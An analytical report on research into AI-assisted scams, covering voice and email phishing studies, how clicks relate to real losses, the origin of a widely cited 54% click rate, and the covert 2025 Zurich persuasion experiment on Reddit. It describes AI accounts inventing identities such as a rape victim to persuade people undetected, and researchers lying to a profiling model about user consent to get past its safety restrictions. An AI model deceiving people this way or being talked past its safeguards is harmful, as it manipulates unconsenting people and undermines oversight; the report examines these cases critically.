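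*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' online summary, reports that some voice systems matched human callers in many of the experiments and sometimes beat them. The caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance. According to Help Net Security, each extra step on the persuasiveness scale multiplied the odds of compliance by 2.58, while sounding human made no separate difference. But the same participants rated the caller and predicted their own response, and someone who has just decided that she would comply is likely to call the caller persuasive. The two answers may therefore partly measure the same thing, which makes it less certain that scammers would gain more from improving the script than the voice.

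The participants were also judging somebody else's phone call, so they didn't have to answer questions while a stranger waited. This could change the result in either direction. Live pressure might make people comply when they would otherwise have thought better of it, but a real target can also hang up after five seconds, before hearing the pitch. The cloned voice belonged to a researcher whom none of the participants knew. Carol might find a clone of her own sister's voice far more convincing, or she might notice a small mistake that a stranger would miss.

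The researchers had also edited out the voice systems' refusals, disclaimers and turn-taking beeps. This is fair for testing how people react to a smooth AI call, which criminals can get from systems with fewer safeguards. But the editing probably overstates how well some of the commercial products would perform as supplied.

### The Brigham Young University figures

KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported in 2026 that research at Brigham Young University had found that AI-written scam messages "fooled people about 28% of the time", compared with 21% for human-written ones. The article also said that AI matched or beat humans at "generating a click on a scam link" in 80% of cases.

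*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; final version August 2026) describes a pilot study with 25 people. Participants first supplied details about their job, their hobbies and something they had posted on social media. Each later received 12 text messages written for them and printed on cards. GPT-4 wrote six and students wrote six. Participants ranked the cards from most to least likely to make them click and marked the point above which they would intend to click. Nobody clicked an actual scam link. The researchers did not tell participants at this stage that the messages were imitation phishing.

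Participants placed 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages (28%) above the line, and 32 of the students' 150 (21%). After Francia and colleagues adjusted for each person having judged several messages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 3 percentage points in the students' favour to 16 in GPT-4's. They concluded that the study did not establish a difference or show that the two were equally good.

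The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper. GPT-4 did better with 12 of the 25 participants, the students did better with seven, and six were tied. GPT-4 therefore matched or beat the students for 18 participants, or 72%. By the same measure, the students matched or beat GPT-4 for 13, or 52%. The article may have used a different calculation.

The human writers were undergraduates who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages for extra credit. The researchers discarded about a third of the students' messages as incomplete or unusable, which made the comparison closer, but the rest are still weak evidence about professional scammers.

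The subject of the message had a clearer effect than its author. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those based on social media. In the workplace simulations, too, the lure mattered more than who wrote the message.

#### Emails about one's own job

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger survey by most of the same team. The researchers asked 180 American workers for their employer, job title and duties, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o used these details to write eight phishing emails for each person. Some emails used only the employer's name, and others used all the details. None of the links worked, and for each email participants chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

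Participants chose to open the link for 31.9% of the least personalised emails and 43.0% of the most personalised, or about 1.3 times as often. KSL reported that a message mentioning a coworker was "2.3 times more likely to be clicked on" than one from a generic organisation, but that number appears to be the odds ratio of 2.29 between the most and least personalised emails. Participants said they would click about 1.5 times as often when an email mentioned a coworker as when it came from a department or organisation. Even this smaller difference may not be due to the coworker, because all the emails that mentioned one also contained every other detail.

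Overall, participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, even though the consent page had told them that they would be judging simulated phishing. They were presumably imagining what they would do if they had not read that page, and people may not be good at predicting this. When Czybik and colleagues sent personalised AI emails to the real inboxes of university staff, about 10% clicked. The two studies used different people, models and messages, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the survey, but it is a reason not to read 36.9% as a click rate.

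### Rating messages and voices

In some studies, participants only judge whether a message looks suspicious or a voice sounds human, without saying what they would do. These judgements are the furthest from Carol's decision to send money, because a person may comply with a request or refuse it whether or not they identify its source correctly.

Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns* (2026) describes a study at two American universities in which five language models wrote about 18,000 phishing emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users. Seventy people recruited through the research recruitment website Prolific then reviewed some of these emails alongside real phishing emails from an industry database. They found the AI emails harder to recognise as phishing and sometimes rated them less suspicious than legitimate emails.

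The raters were apparently reading messages tailored to other people. A stranger may find a reference to a birthday trip to Lisbon charming, but the person who took the trip may wonder how the sender knew about it. Workers in the email survey, who read messages about themselves, often lost trust when a detail was wrong. One worker, who did not write lesson plans, complained that an email had mentioned them. Someone rating another person's email cannot catch such mistakes, so the study probably overstates how convincing the personalisation would be. The database emails were also often impersonal and badly written, which made it easier for the AI's messages to look good by comparison.

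In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam voice recordings, half of them with human speakers, to 22 people and asked whether each speaker was human or AI. Participants were right 37.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The recordings used just two AI voices and two human speakers, so the poor score may come from a human speaker who happened to sound robotic. Each clip lasted 10 to 15 seconds and ended before the scammer had asked for anything.

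The larger voice study shows how easily such a test can mislead. Participants correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but they also labelled human callers as AI about two times in three. If half the calls had been human, they would have been right only slightly more often than by guessing. Help Net Security notes that a bank with a genuine reason to phone its customers now has to deal with this suspicion of callers.

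### How awareness and low stakes change behaviour

People who know that a study is about phishing tend to do better at avoiding it. In *Phishing for the Truth*, published in 2013, Parsons and colleagues asked 117 people to play the role of an office worker and deal with 50 emails, some of them phishing. They told only half the participants what the study was about. The informed half handled the phishing emails better and took longer over their decisions. They were better at telling phishing from genuine messages, rather than simply more suspicious of every email.

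Awareness therefore makes a measured compliance rate too low. Francia and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have had this problem, since it opened with questions about phishing and participants knew that the emails were simulated. The card study should have been less affected, because participants learned only later what they had been reading. But an interviewer sat with them, and they may have given the answers they thought she wanted.

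Imaginary stakes have the opposite effect and raise the rate of compliance. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 67 bank customers carried out online banking tasks. Some used their own accounts and passwords, while others played a role. At each login the researchers added a more alarming sign that the site was unsafe, ending with a full-page warning, and recorded who still entered a password. The role-players behaved significantly less securely than the people using their own passwords. They had less reason to be careful, because a stolen password would not have put their own money at risk.

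Real stakes did not make everyone careful. When the researchers removed an image that the bank normally displayed to prove that its site was genuine, 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords. Having something to lose makes people more careful only if they notice that something is wrong. The laboratory may also have reassured participants that nobody would steal from them, so customers at home might have been more cautious.

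A small bonus puts more at stake than role-play but less than a person's own savings. Participants in the finance task could lose money, but only money the researchers had just given them. People often take more risks with a windfall than with their own savings, which economists call the house-money effect. This probably also inflates measured compliance. The size of the error is unknown, and researchers can't ethically measure it by having a participant risk $8,400 of her own money.

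Most of these studies combine several biases. Participants in the email survey knew about the phishing, which should have made them warier, but they had nothing to lose, which should have made them less careful. They were also predicting their behaviour rather than acting. They may say they would report the email in order to seem sensible, or choose the answer that seems to interest the researchers in order to be helpful. The net direction of these biases is unknown, and they may not cancel out. One experiment could measure some of them by varying both whether participants know the subject and whether they use an invented account or their own.

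Awareness can distort even a comparison between AI and humans, although researchers often reply that any bias will affect both sides equally. The comparison would hold if awareness reduced every rate by the same proportion, but Parsons and colleagues found that it makes people better at telling messages apart. Suppose 20% of unwarned people would fall for a careless human email and 22% for a polished AI one. Warned participants look harder and spot more of the careless email's mistakes, so the rates fall to 8% and 16%. The study would then report that AI was twice as effective as the human, when it was only 10% more effective among unwarned people.

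## What a proxy result says about real losses

A researcher who knows how many people clicked on a fraudulent email still has to work out how many would have lost money. If the email leads to a false payment page, the chance of a loss is the product of three probabilities:

P(loss) = P(click) × P(submit | click) × P(payment completes | submit)

The vertical bar means "given". The second factor is the share of clickers who submit their details, and the third is the share of submissions that end with money leaving the victim's account. The formula is exact if everyone who loses money goes through all three steps. Phishing simulations measure the first factor and sometimes the second, but no ethical study can take participants' money to measure the third.

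### How a better lure can cause fewer losses

All the numbers in this table are invented. The first column of percentages counts replies for the conversation and clicks for the other two.

| Approach | Click or reply | Submit, given a click | Payment completes, given submission | Lose money | Victims per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lure | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.4% | 240 |
| AI lure | 30% | 25% | 20% | 1.5% | 150 |
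| AI conversation | 8% | 60% | 70% | 3.4% | 336 |

The AI lure draws 50% more clicks than the plain one but causes over a third fewer losses. Measuring submissions would not reveal the lower losses, because 7.5% of all recipients submit their details to the AI lure and 6% to the plain one. This could happen if a polished email attracts careful people who would have ignored a crude one. They click, and some fill in the form, but most stop when their bank shows a warning.

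The conversation has the opposite pattern. Few people answer a stranger's first message, so a study that counted replies would rank it last, yet it produces the most victims because the people who do answer keep talking. Romance-baiting scammers choose this pattern deliberately. A trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that his team had to learn each target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations before deciding whether to continue.

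The last factor may also depend on senior scammers, whom the experiment did not test. In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on first contact and building trust, and then had to hand the victim to senior staff. Even if the 46% compliance rate in their own experiment were exact, it would not measure how many people would pay after that handover.

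The formula also leaves out the size of the loss. If victims of the plain lure lose $200 on average and victims of the AI lure lose $1,000, the average loss per recipient is $4.80 for the plain lure and $15 for the AI lure, even though the AI lure has fewer victims. Rare frauds can therefore matter a great deal. Microsoft (2025) reports in its *Digital Defense Report* that business email compromise, in which criminals typically use a hijacked work account to commit fraud, made up only 2% of the threats it observed but was the outcome of 21% of attacks, ahead of ransomware at 16%.

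### Evidence on the later steps

The share of clickers who submit their details varies widely. In the first exercise of *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company*, 26% of participants clicked and 17% entered data, which means 13 of the 20 clickers (65%) did so. With so few clickers, the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. In the university study by Bethany and colleagues, the share ranged from 23% to about half, depending on the lure.

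Larger datasets do not always give a usable figure. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them. The credential submission rate was 2.99%, but it covers only the campaigns where submission was possible, so dividing it by the click rate, which gives 24%, does not show what share of clickers submitted credentials. If 6% of recipients clicked in those campaigns, about half of the clickers submitted credentials, and if 20% clicked, only 15% did.

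In *Phishing in Organizations*, the company did not record whether submitted passwords were valid, so the number of dangerous actions may be too high. Three of the study's eight emails carried an attachment instead of a link. For these, the researchers set the number of clicks equal to the number of people who enabled the harmful feature, so the conversion rate from clicks to dangerous actions is 100% by definition.

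The third factor depends heavily on how the scammer plans to get the money. A stolen password may be useless if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone. Microsoft estimates that such multifactor authentication reduces risk by more than 99%. But it also reports that over 97% of attacks on accounts are password guessing, so the 99% figure may mostly reflect attacks in which nobody talks to the victim. A scammer in conversation with Carol can ask her to read out the code. If she makes the transfer herself, she will enter the code without being asked, so requiring it won't prevent the loss.

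In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, among people who engaged with the scammer, about 22% lost money to phishing, 31% to job scams and 56% to online-purchase scams. These rates are rough because they come only from people who reported a scam, but they suggest that no single conversion rate from engagement to loss would suit every kind of fraud.

### A test from medicine

Medical researchers also measure one outcome in place of another. A cancer trial may take many years to show whether a treatment extends life, so researchers look for an earlier sign, called a surrogate endpoint. *Identification of surrogate endpoints in patients with locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, for example, examines whether survival without treatment failure at two or three years could substitute for overall survival at five years.

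In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for such substitutes. As *Informed decision‐making* quotes him, a substitute should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". The cancer study applies the test as four conditions. The treatment must affect both the true outcome and the substitute. The substitute must predict the true outcome and account for the treatment's full effect on it. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because the treatment must have no other way of changing the outcome.

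For a phishing study, the treatment is the choice of lure, the substitute is the click and the true outcome is the loss. The last condition then requires that people who click are equally likely to lose money whichever lure they clicked on:

P(loss | click, AI lure) = P(loss | click, plain lure)

The invented lures fail this test. Of the people who click, 12% lose money to the plain lure and 5% to the AI lure. Of those who reply to the conversation, 42% lose money. If the AI lure's rate had also been 12%, then 3.6% of its recipients would have lost money, and the two lures' click rates would have had the same order and ratio as their loss rates.

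For a single email, clicks may be a fair proxy for losses when comparing AI and human writers, because the AI has no further influence once the recipient has clicked, and both versions can lead to the same page. Results from Bethany and colleagues allow a partial check, using submitted data in place of losses. Among people who clicked on the supervisor's request, 49% entered data if a human had written it and 52% if GPT-4 had. For the eclipse glasses, the shares were 37% and 41%. For the job offer, they were 27% and 19%, but only about 70 people clicked on each version, so chance could explain the gap. Clicks therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for submissions when two writers use the same story. They are a poor substitute when the stories differ, since the overall share of clickers who entered data was more than twice as high for the supervisor's request as for the job offer.

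Clicks are likely to be a poor proxy for losses in an adaptive conversation because the AI continues to influence the victim after the click. If Carol hesitates at the sign-in page, the AI, posing as "Daniel," can reassure her. It can also tell her in advance that her bank's warning is routine and that she should ignore it. She might even ignore the link and send the money through her own banking app, and a study that counted clicks would then record her as safe.

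*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes a related method, principal stratification, which compares what would happen to the same person under each treatment. A substitute outcome passes only if the treatment changes the true outcome solely for people whose substitute outcome it also changes. Suppose Carol would click on either an ordinary email or Daniel's link, but would pay only after talking to Daniel. The conversation would cost her $8,400 without changing whether she clicked, so the click fails this version of the test too.

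When a study measures a later step, the AI has fewer chances left to affect the outcome. If the study ends when Carol presses send on a dummy payment page, Daniel has already had his chance to talk her past the warning. He could still increase the final loss by persuading her not to call her bank the next morning, when it might recover some of the money.

Some statisticians consider Prentice's test too strict even for medicine. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the test's main requirement as "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and the CONSORT-Surrogate paper describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. Doctors can follow patients until they recover or die and then check whether the early sign predicted the outcome, but fraud researchers cannot run the test on their own experiments because they would have to cause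 real losses. The test still helps identify which steps the AI could influence after the measurement ends.

### Which lure is better, by how much, and how many victims

A substitute that fails Prentice's test can still support the modest conclusion that the AI lure causes more losses than the plain one, because that conclusion does not require equal conversion rates. If 30% of recipients click the AI lure and 20% click the plain one, the AI lure causes more losses as long as its clickers lose money at more than two-thirds of the rate of the plain lure's clickers. If 12% of the plain lure's clickers lose money, the threshold is 8%. A wider gap in clicks leaves more room for error. With click rates of 54% and 12%, the AI lure's clickers would need to lose money at just over 22% of the other group's rate. A large difference in clicks is therefore decent evidence about which single email is more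 dangerous, provided that the later steps are similar.

It is harder to say how much more dangerous AI makes a scam. Getting 1.5 times as many clicks makes a scam 1.5 times as effective only if people who click are equally likely to be defrauded with or without AI. If that isn't known, researchers have to measure both rates. Participants' awareness of being studied can also distort the ratio.

Predicting how many people will lose money is harder still, because it requires knowing every factor for the real population and how many people the scammer reaches. Suppose a scammer delivers a million AI emails and 30% of recipients click. There are 36,000 victims if 12% of the clickers lose money and 300 if 0.1% do, and even a perfectly accurate click study would not be enough to determine which.

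The number of people reached can also matter more than the click rate. According to the security training vendor Phishing Tackle, the AI system that Czybik and colleagues built took roughly 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, while the human expert took about seven minutes. In an hour, the system writes 80 emails and gets about eight clicks at its 10.0% click rate, while the expert gets about two clicks at 24.2%. A criminal who wants as many clicks as possible would therefore use the AI system, even though each of the expert's emails is more likely to get a click.

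### How many victims a direct experiment would need

Suppose an ethics board allowed a team to measure losses directly. The team would need far more participants than a click study, because losses are rare. A standard approximation for the number of people in each of two equal groups is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the team wants to tell apart. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (power) and a 5% chance of reporting one if there is none (significance level).

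| Rates to tell apart | People per group | Events in the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, 20% and 30% | about 290 | 145 clicks |
| Losses, 2.4% and 1.5% | about 3,700 | 144 victims |
| Losses, 0.5% and 0.75% | about 15,600 | 195 victims |

The first and last rows both compare rates that differ by a factor of 1.5, but the last needs 31,200 participants, about 54 times as many. That is more than the 19,789 employees in the UC San Diego Health study. If each of the 195 victims lost as much as Carol, the team would take about $1.6 million from them and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

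To tell apart rates that differ by a factor of about 1.5, a study needs roughly 140 to 200 events at any of the rates in the table, although the number of participants needed rises steeply as the rate falls. The larger the ratio between the rates, the fewer events the study needs. In a click study each event is a harmless click, but in a loss study each event is a person losing money. The team cannot avoid these losses by choosing a rarer kind of loss or recruiting more people.

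The middle row compares the plain and AI lures from the first table. A click study with 290 people per group would probably find that the AI lure got significantly more clicks, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it also causes more losses, when the plain lure does. To discover the mistake, the team would have to measure losses in about 3,700 people per group, and 144 of them would be victims. Ending the study at a dummy payment button would avoid creating victims, but it might still take thousands of participants because few people get that far.

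The same arithmetic applies to the differences a small click study can detect. Heiding and colleagues planned their 2024 spear-phishing experiment for 80% power at a 5% significance level. They expected a large effect, so they aimed for 100 to 125 people, and 101 took part. Distinguishing a 54% click rate from a 12% one takes about 16 people per group, and they had about 25. Distinguishing 54% from 44% would take about 390, so the experiment could not show that the AI matched a human expert.

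### Whether clicks predict real compromises

Researchers could partly avoid these problems if they knew that people who click on simulations are the ones who later fall for real attacks. No published study appears to have compared clicks on simulations with real compromises.

The closest evidence comes from a laboratory task. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) asked people to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. The participants were from the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running study that records what happens on people's own computers. The researchers compared each person's score with the malicious software, web addresses and files on that person's machine and found no relationship. Scores did correlate with answers to a questionnaire about how people intended to behave online.

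This result is a reason for caution about using one substitute measure to validate another. The task and the questionnaire agreed, which might have reassured a researcher without access to the computers, but the task did not predict the harm. The result doesn't settle the question about clicks, because sorting emails in a study differs from opening one at work, and malicious software can reach a computer without any phishing email. The data may also have been too noisy to show a relationship. Similarly, older people in Chicago who complied with the staged calls were no more likely to report past fraud.

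A single click is also a weak guide to whether a person will click again. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 20% of employees who clicked in one campaign clicked again in the next, compared with an average click rate of about 12%. This suggests that some people are more prone to clicking than others. After clicking, employees saw a page meant to teach them about phishing, which may have lowered the repeat rate.

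An employer with records of both simulations and real security incidents could test whether the two are linked without deceiving anyone further. Suppose 20,000 employees receive a simulation and 12% click. Over the following year, a real criminal compromises the accounts of 1% of the clickers and 0.5% of the others, which is 24 clickers and 88 others. A study of this size would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting that difference, so several employers would probably need to combine their records. The result would apply to work accounts, so a separate study would have to link people's behaviour to losses from their own savings.

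### The history of the 54% figure

In October 2025 Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* stated that 54% of recipients clicked when AI automated the phishing, while ordinary phishing emails drew clicks from only 12%. It put the increase at 4.5 times and added that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The report gives these figures in a passage on how phishing had changed over the previous year. Microsoft's post introducing the report, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), says the report covers trends from July 2024 to June 2025.

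The 54% click rate in Microsoft's report almost certainly comes from the experiment in the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues. Both click rates in the report match those in the preprint, which also includes an estimate that AI could increase profits by up to 50 times. Microsoft cites the preprint in a reference note, but it attaches the note to the sentence on profit and gives no source beside the click rates. Microsoft also says in the report that it screens 5 billion emails a day, so a reader could easily assume that the company measured the click rates itself.

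It therefore describes 13 or 14 people in a group of about 25 volunteers who were expecting targeted marketing emails. The 4.5-fold increase is just as uncertain, because with groups this small the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14.

Microsoft's passage also omits the experiment's most important comparison, with an email written by human experts. That email also drew clicks from 54% of its recipients, so the gap between 54% and 12% can't be credited to AI. Microsoft's claim that AI could send highly targeted emails to thousands of people at minimal cost is easier to defend, since that advantage doesn't require the AI to write better than a person.

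The 50-fold increase in profit needs more caution than the click rates because Heiding and colleagues recorded only whether people clicked. A click alone earns a criminal nothing, so any estimate of profit has to rely on other sources for what happens after the click. According to Microsoft's reference note, the estimate applies to attacks on large groups, a condition that is easy to leave out when repeating the number.

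As others repeated the figure, they left out more about the experiment behind it. A summary published by Microsoft puts the 54%, which came from about 25 volunteers, beside a statistic based on 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, without indicating the difference in scale. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* credits the technology site The Register and Microsoft's report. It describes AI emails as 4.5 times more likely to "fool recipients", although the experiment could not show how many people who clicked would have entered a password.

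The experiment was published in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), with the same 101 participants and the same four click rates. Someone who found the 54% figure in the preprint, Microsoft's report, the trade press and the journal might count four sources, but all four depend on the same group of about 25 people.

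## The 2025 Reddit persuasion experiment and its backlash

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to argue with members of a Reddit forum without their knowledge or consent. The researchers wanted to see whether AI could change people's opinions, and they never asked anyone for money or a password. But a study of fraud conducted the same way would face many of the same objections.

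### How the experiment worked

On the forum, r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply has to challenge some part of the opinion. Posters award a publicly visible mark, called a "delta", to replies that lead them to change or reconsider their view. The forum had almost four million members at the time.

The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the researchers' method and early results. Their software selected new posts that language models could answer without knowing about recent events, then randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

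| Who replied | What the reply was based on | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post alone | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, tuned to the community | The post, answered by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
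| Human members | Whatever they chose to write | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Many of the replies claimed personal experience that no AI system has. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post that told members about the experiment, listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 657 (43%) made first-person claims to an identity. They used a language model to label the comments, and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels.

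The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* suggests that the invented identities were part of the personalised condition. That can't be the whole explanation if the three conditions were about equal in size, because 43% is more than a third. The public archive does not link comments to conditions, so nobody outside the team can check whether the invented identities made the replies more persuasive.

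### Why the published counts differ

The Decoder gives a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The moderators' figure of about 1,700, which many news reports repeated, seems to be the same total, rounded. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed used is smaller, perhaps because Reddit or the posters had deleted some comments before anyone saved them. The abstract, an interim report written while the experiment was still running, covers 1,061 posts.

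Unlike other accounts, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,700 comments in 404 threads over one month. The archive alone covers 1,515 threads, and the experiment lasted about four months. The number 404 may come from confusion with 404 Media, a news site that reported on the experiment.

The number of accounts also varies between reports. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports that the researchers said they started with 34. Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their comments from everyone else. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, according to the newspaper. This must be their combined output, because 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day.

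The deltas are harder to reconcile. If 137 of 1,783 comments earned one, the overall rate is 7.7%, well below the 17% and 18% in the abstract. Most of the gap probably comes from deleted posts. The researchers had replied to 1,061 posts but discarded every one that was later deleted, leaving 478. At the abstract's rates, those 478 posts would have earned about 70 deltas. If none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%.

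### How much the results show

The experiment's main strength was its realism. People were defending opinions they had chosen to post, were unpaid, and had no reason to suspect they were being studied. The researchers argued that earlier studies, which often used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, could not reproduce these conditions. This is a fair criticism of many of the fraud studies described earlier.

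The researchers also report that no forum member suggested that AI had written the comments. They take this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit caught 21 of their 34 accounts in two weeks, which the abstract does not mention.

The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers, which weakens the comparison with humans. People choose which posts to answer, and many write hasty replies with little hope of earning a delta. The system answered each post once, with the best of 16 drafts. The researchers checked that replying quickly did not explain the AI's advantage. They also compared the AI with experienced members who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and its personalised replies did better than 98% of them. This comparison is more demanding, but it still doesn't show how those members would have done on the same posts.

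The human rate also pools replies from the whole forum, so busy threads count for more. Suppose one post gets five human replies and another gets 95, and each poster awards one delta. The pooled human rate is 2%. An AI system that replied once to each post, and did as well as the average human there, would have a 20% chance of a delta on the first and about a 1% chance on the second. Its average rate would be about 10.5%, five times the human rate, even though it was no more persuasive. Real threads may differ less, but the researchers report no comparison with human replies to the same posts, so it's unclear how much of the AI's apparent advantage comes from this effect.

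Discarding the deleted posts could also distort the rates. Some posters may delete a post because they are embarrassed to be losing the argument, and others because nobody has persuaded them and they are bored. The second kind of deletion would inflate the AI's rate, and the researchers do not report whether they treated the human replies the same way. Even the lowest estimate, 6.6%, is more than twice the human rate, but the problem with busy threads could account for a gap of that size.

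Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’*, also note that some of the posters may have been bots themselves. This makes it harder to say how many people changed their minds, but it weakens the comparison between AI and humans less, since human members would have been arguing with the same bots.

The comparison between the three AI conditions is more reliable, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. Personalised replies earned deltas about one percentage point more often than generic ones. With about 160 posts in each condition, the true difference could be from roughly 7 points in favour of generic replies to 10 points in favour of personalised ones. The profiling therefore produced no measurable benefit, although it became one of the main reasons for the backlash. Replies from the model tuned to the community did worse than both,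 but the other two conditions used a different mix of models, so the tuning may not be the reason.

A delta is also a fairly loose measure of persuasion. A poster gives up nothing by awarding one, and can do so for a reply that changes a small part of their view. The forum's members have come to hear opposing arguments, so they may be easier to persuade than people who haven't asked for them. The researchers did not check whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

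Nobody has peer-reviewed the results, and probably nobody will. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that outsiders may never fully assess the team's conclusions because the team agreed not to publish. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told the magazine that the general finding, that AI is more persuasive than most people, fits with laboratory experiments. That makes the finding more plausible, but it also means the covert experiment added less than its authors claimed.

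### What the ethics committee knew

In April 2024 an ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The committee considered the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules.

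The researchers did not have to follow this advice, because the committee's opinions are not legally binding. They later acknowledged to the forum's moderators that they had broken its ban on undisclosed AI comments, but said that the university's review board had approved the study and gave an approval number. Both accounts may be accurate if the committee could approve a study while giving advice that the researchers were free to ignore. However, someone used to American review boards would expect approval to involve much more than nonbinding advice.

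The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the team switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the committee again. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision that let a team submit a group of studies before settling every detail. If the moderators are right, the committee never assessed the profiling.

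It is also unclear who was responsible for the experiment. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. It therefore held the researchers responsible. Yet the team had used the university's review to defend the experiment, and the university later gave the principal investigator a formal warning. If the principal investigator is the lead researcher who had left, which is uncertain, a warning from a former employer may not have much effect.

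### From disclosure to withdrawal

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to tell the forum about it. The moderators instead filed a complaint with the university, asking it to apologise, review how the study was approved and advise against publication.

The university replied that it had investigated and issued the warning, but could not legally prevent publication. It also thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the project "yields important insights" and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. The moderators rejected this and on 26 April told the forum what had happened.

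Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending "formal legal demands" to the university and the researchers. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit had banned all the accounts and that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

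The researchers at first defended their work, then issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". They remained anonymous. One of them told Giovanni Spitale, a researcher at the same university who opposed the experiment, that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced how the legal demands or the internal investigation ended. Sen and colleagues write that the moderators and Reddit went as far as "bringing legal action", but news reports from the time mention only the demands. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo in 2025 that she had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she did not yet know whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers.

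### The objections and the researchers' replies

Critics objected to several different things, and the researchers had a better answer to some than to others.

The most basic objection was that nobody had consented. The researchers replied that an experiment with consent could not show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts", as they would be if a malicious actor targeted them. They also pointed out that the forum's members had asked for arguments against their own views. Research on warned participants suggests that the first reply is largely correct, but it explains only why the researchers wanted to avoid asking for consent and doesn't show that they were entitled to. The second reply is weaker because members had invited arguments from people, as the forum's rules specified.

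The invented identities are harder to defend, because the experiment did not need them. The researchers could have posted AI-written arguments about sexual violence without claiming they came from a survivor. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research objects in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the accounts also misrepresented the marginalised groups they claimed to belong to. This harms people who may never have read the comments. The researchers replied that a team member had read every comment before it appeared and that none of them "advocate for harmful positions". But The Decoder describes an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, so either the reviewer missed that comment or the team did not consider it harmful.

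The researchers defended the profiling by saying they had inferred only broad characteristics and used a two-step process to protect privacy. The Decoder found that this did not fully match their preregistered plan, which called for the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. Alpert and Adams believe they did this to get around the models' safety restrictions.

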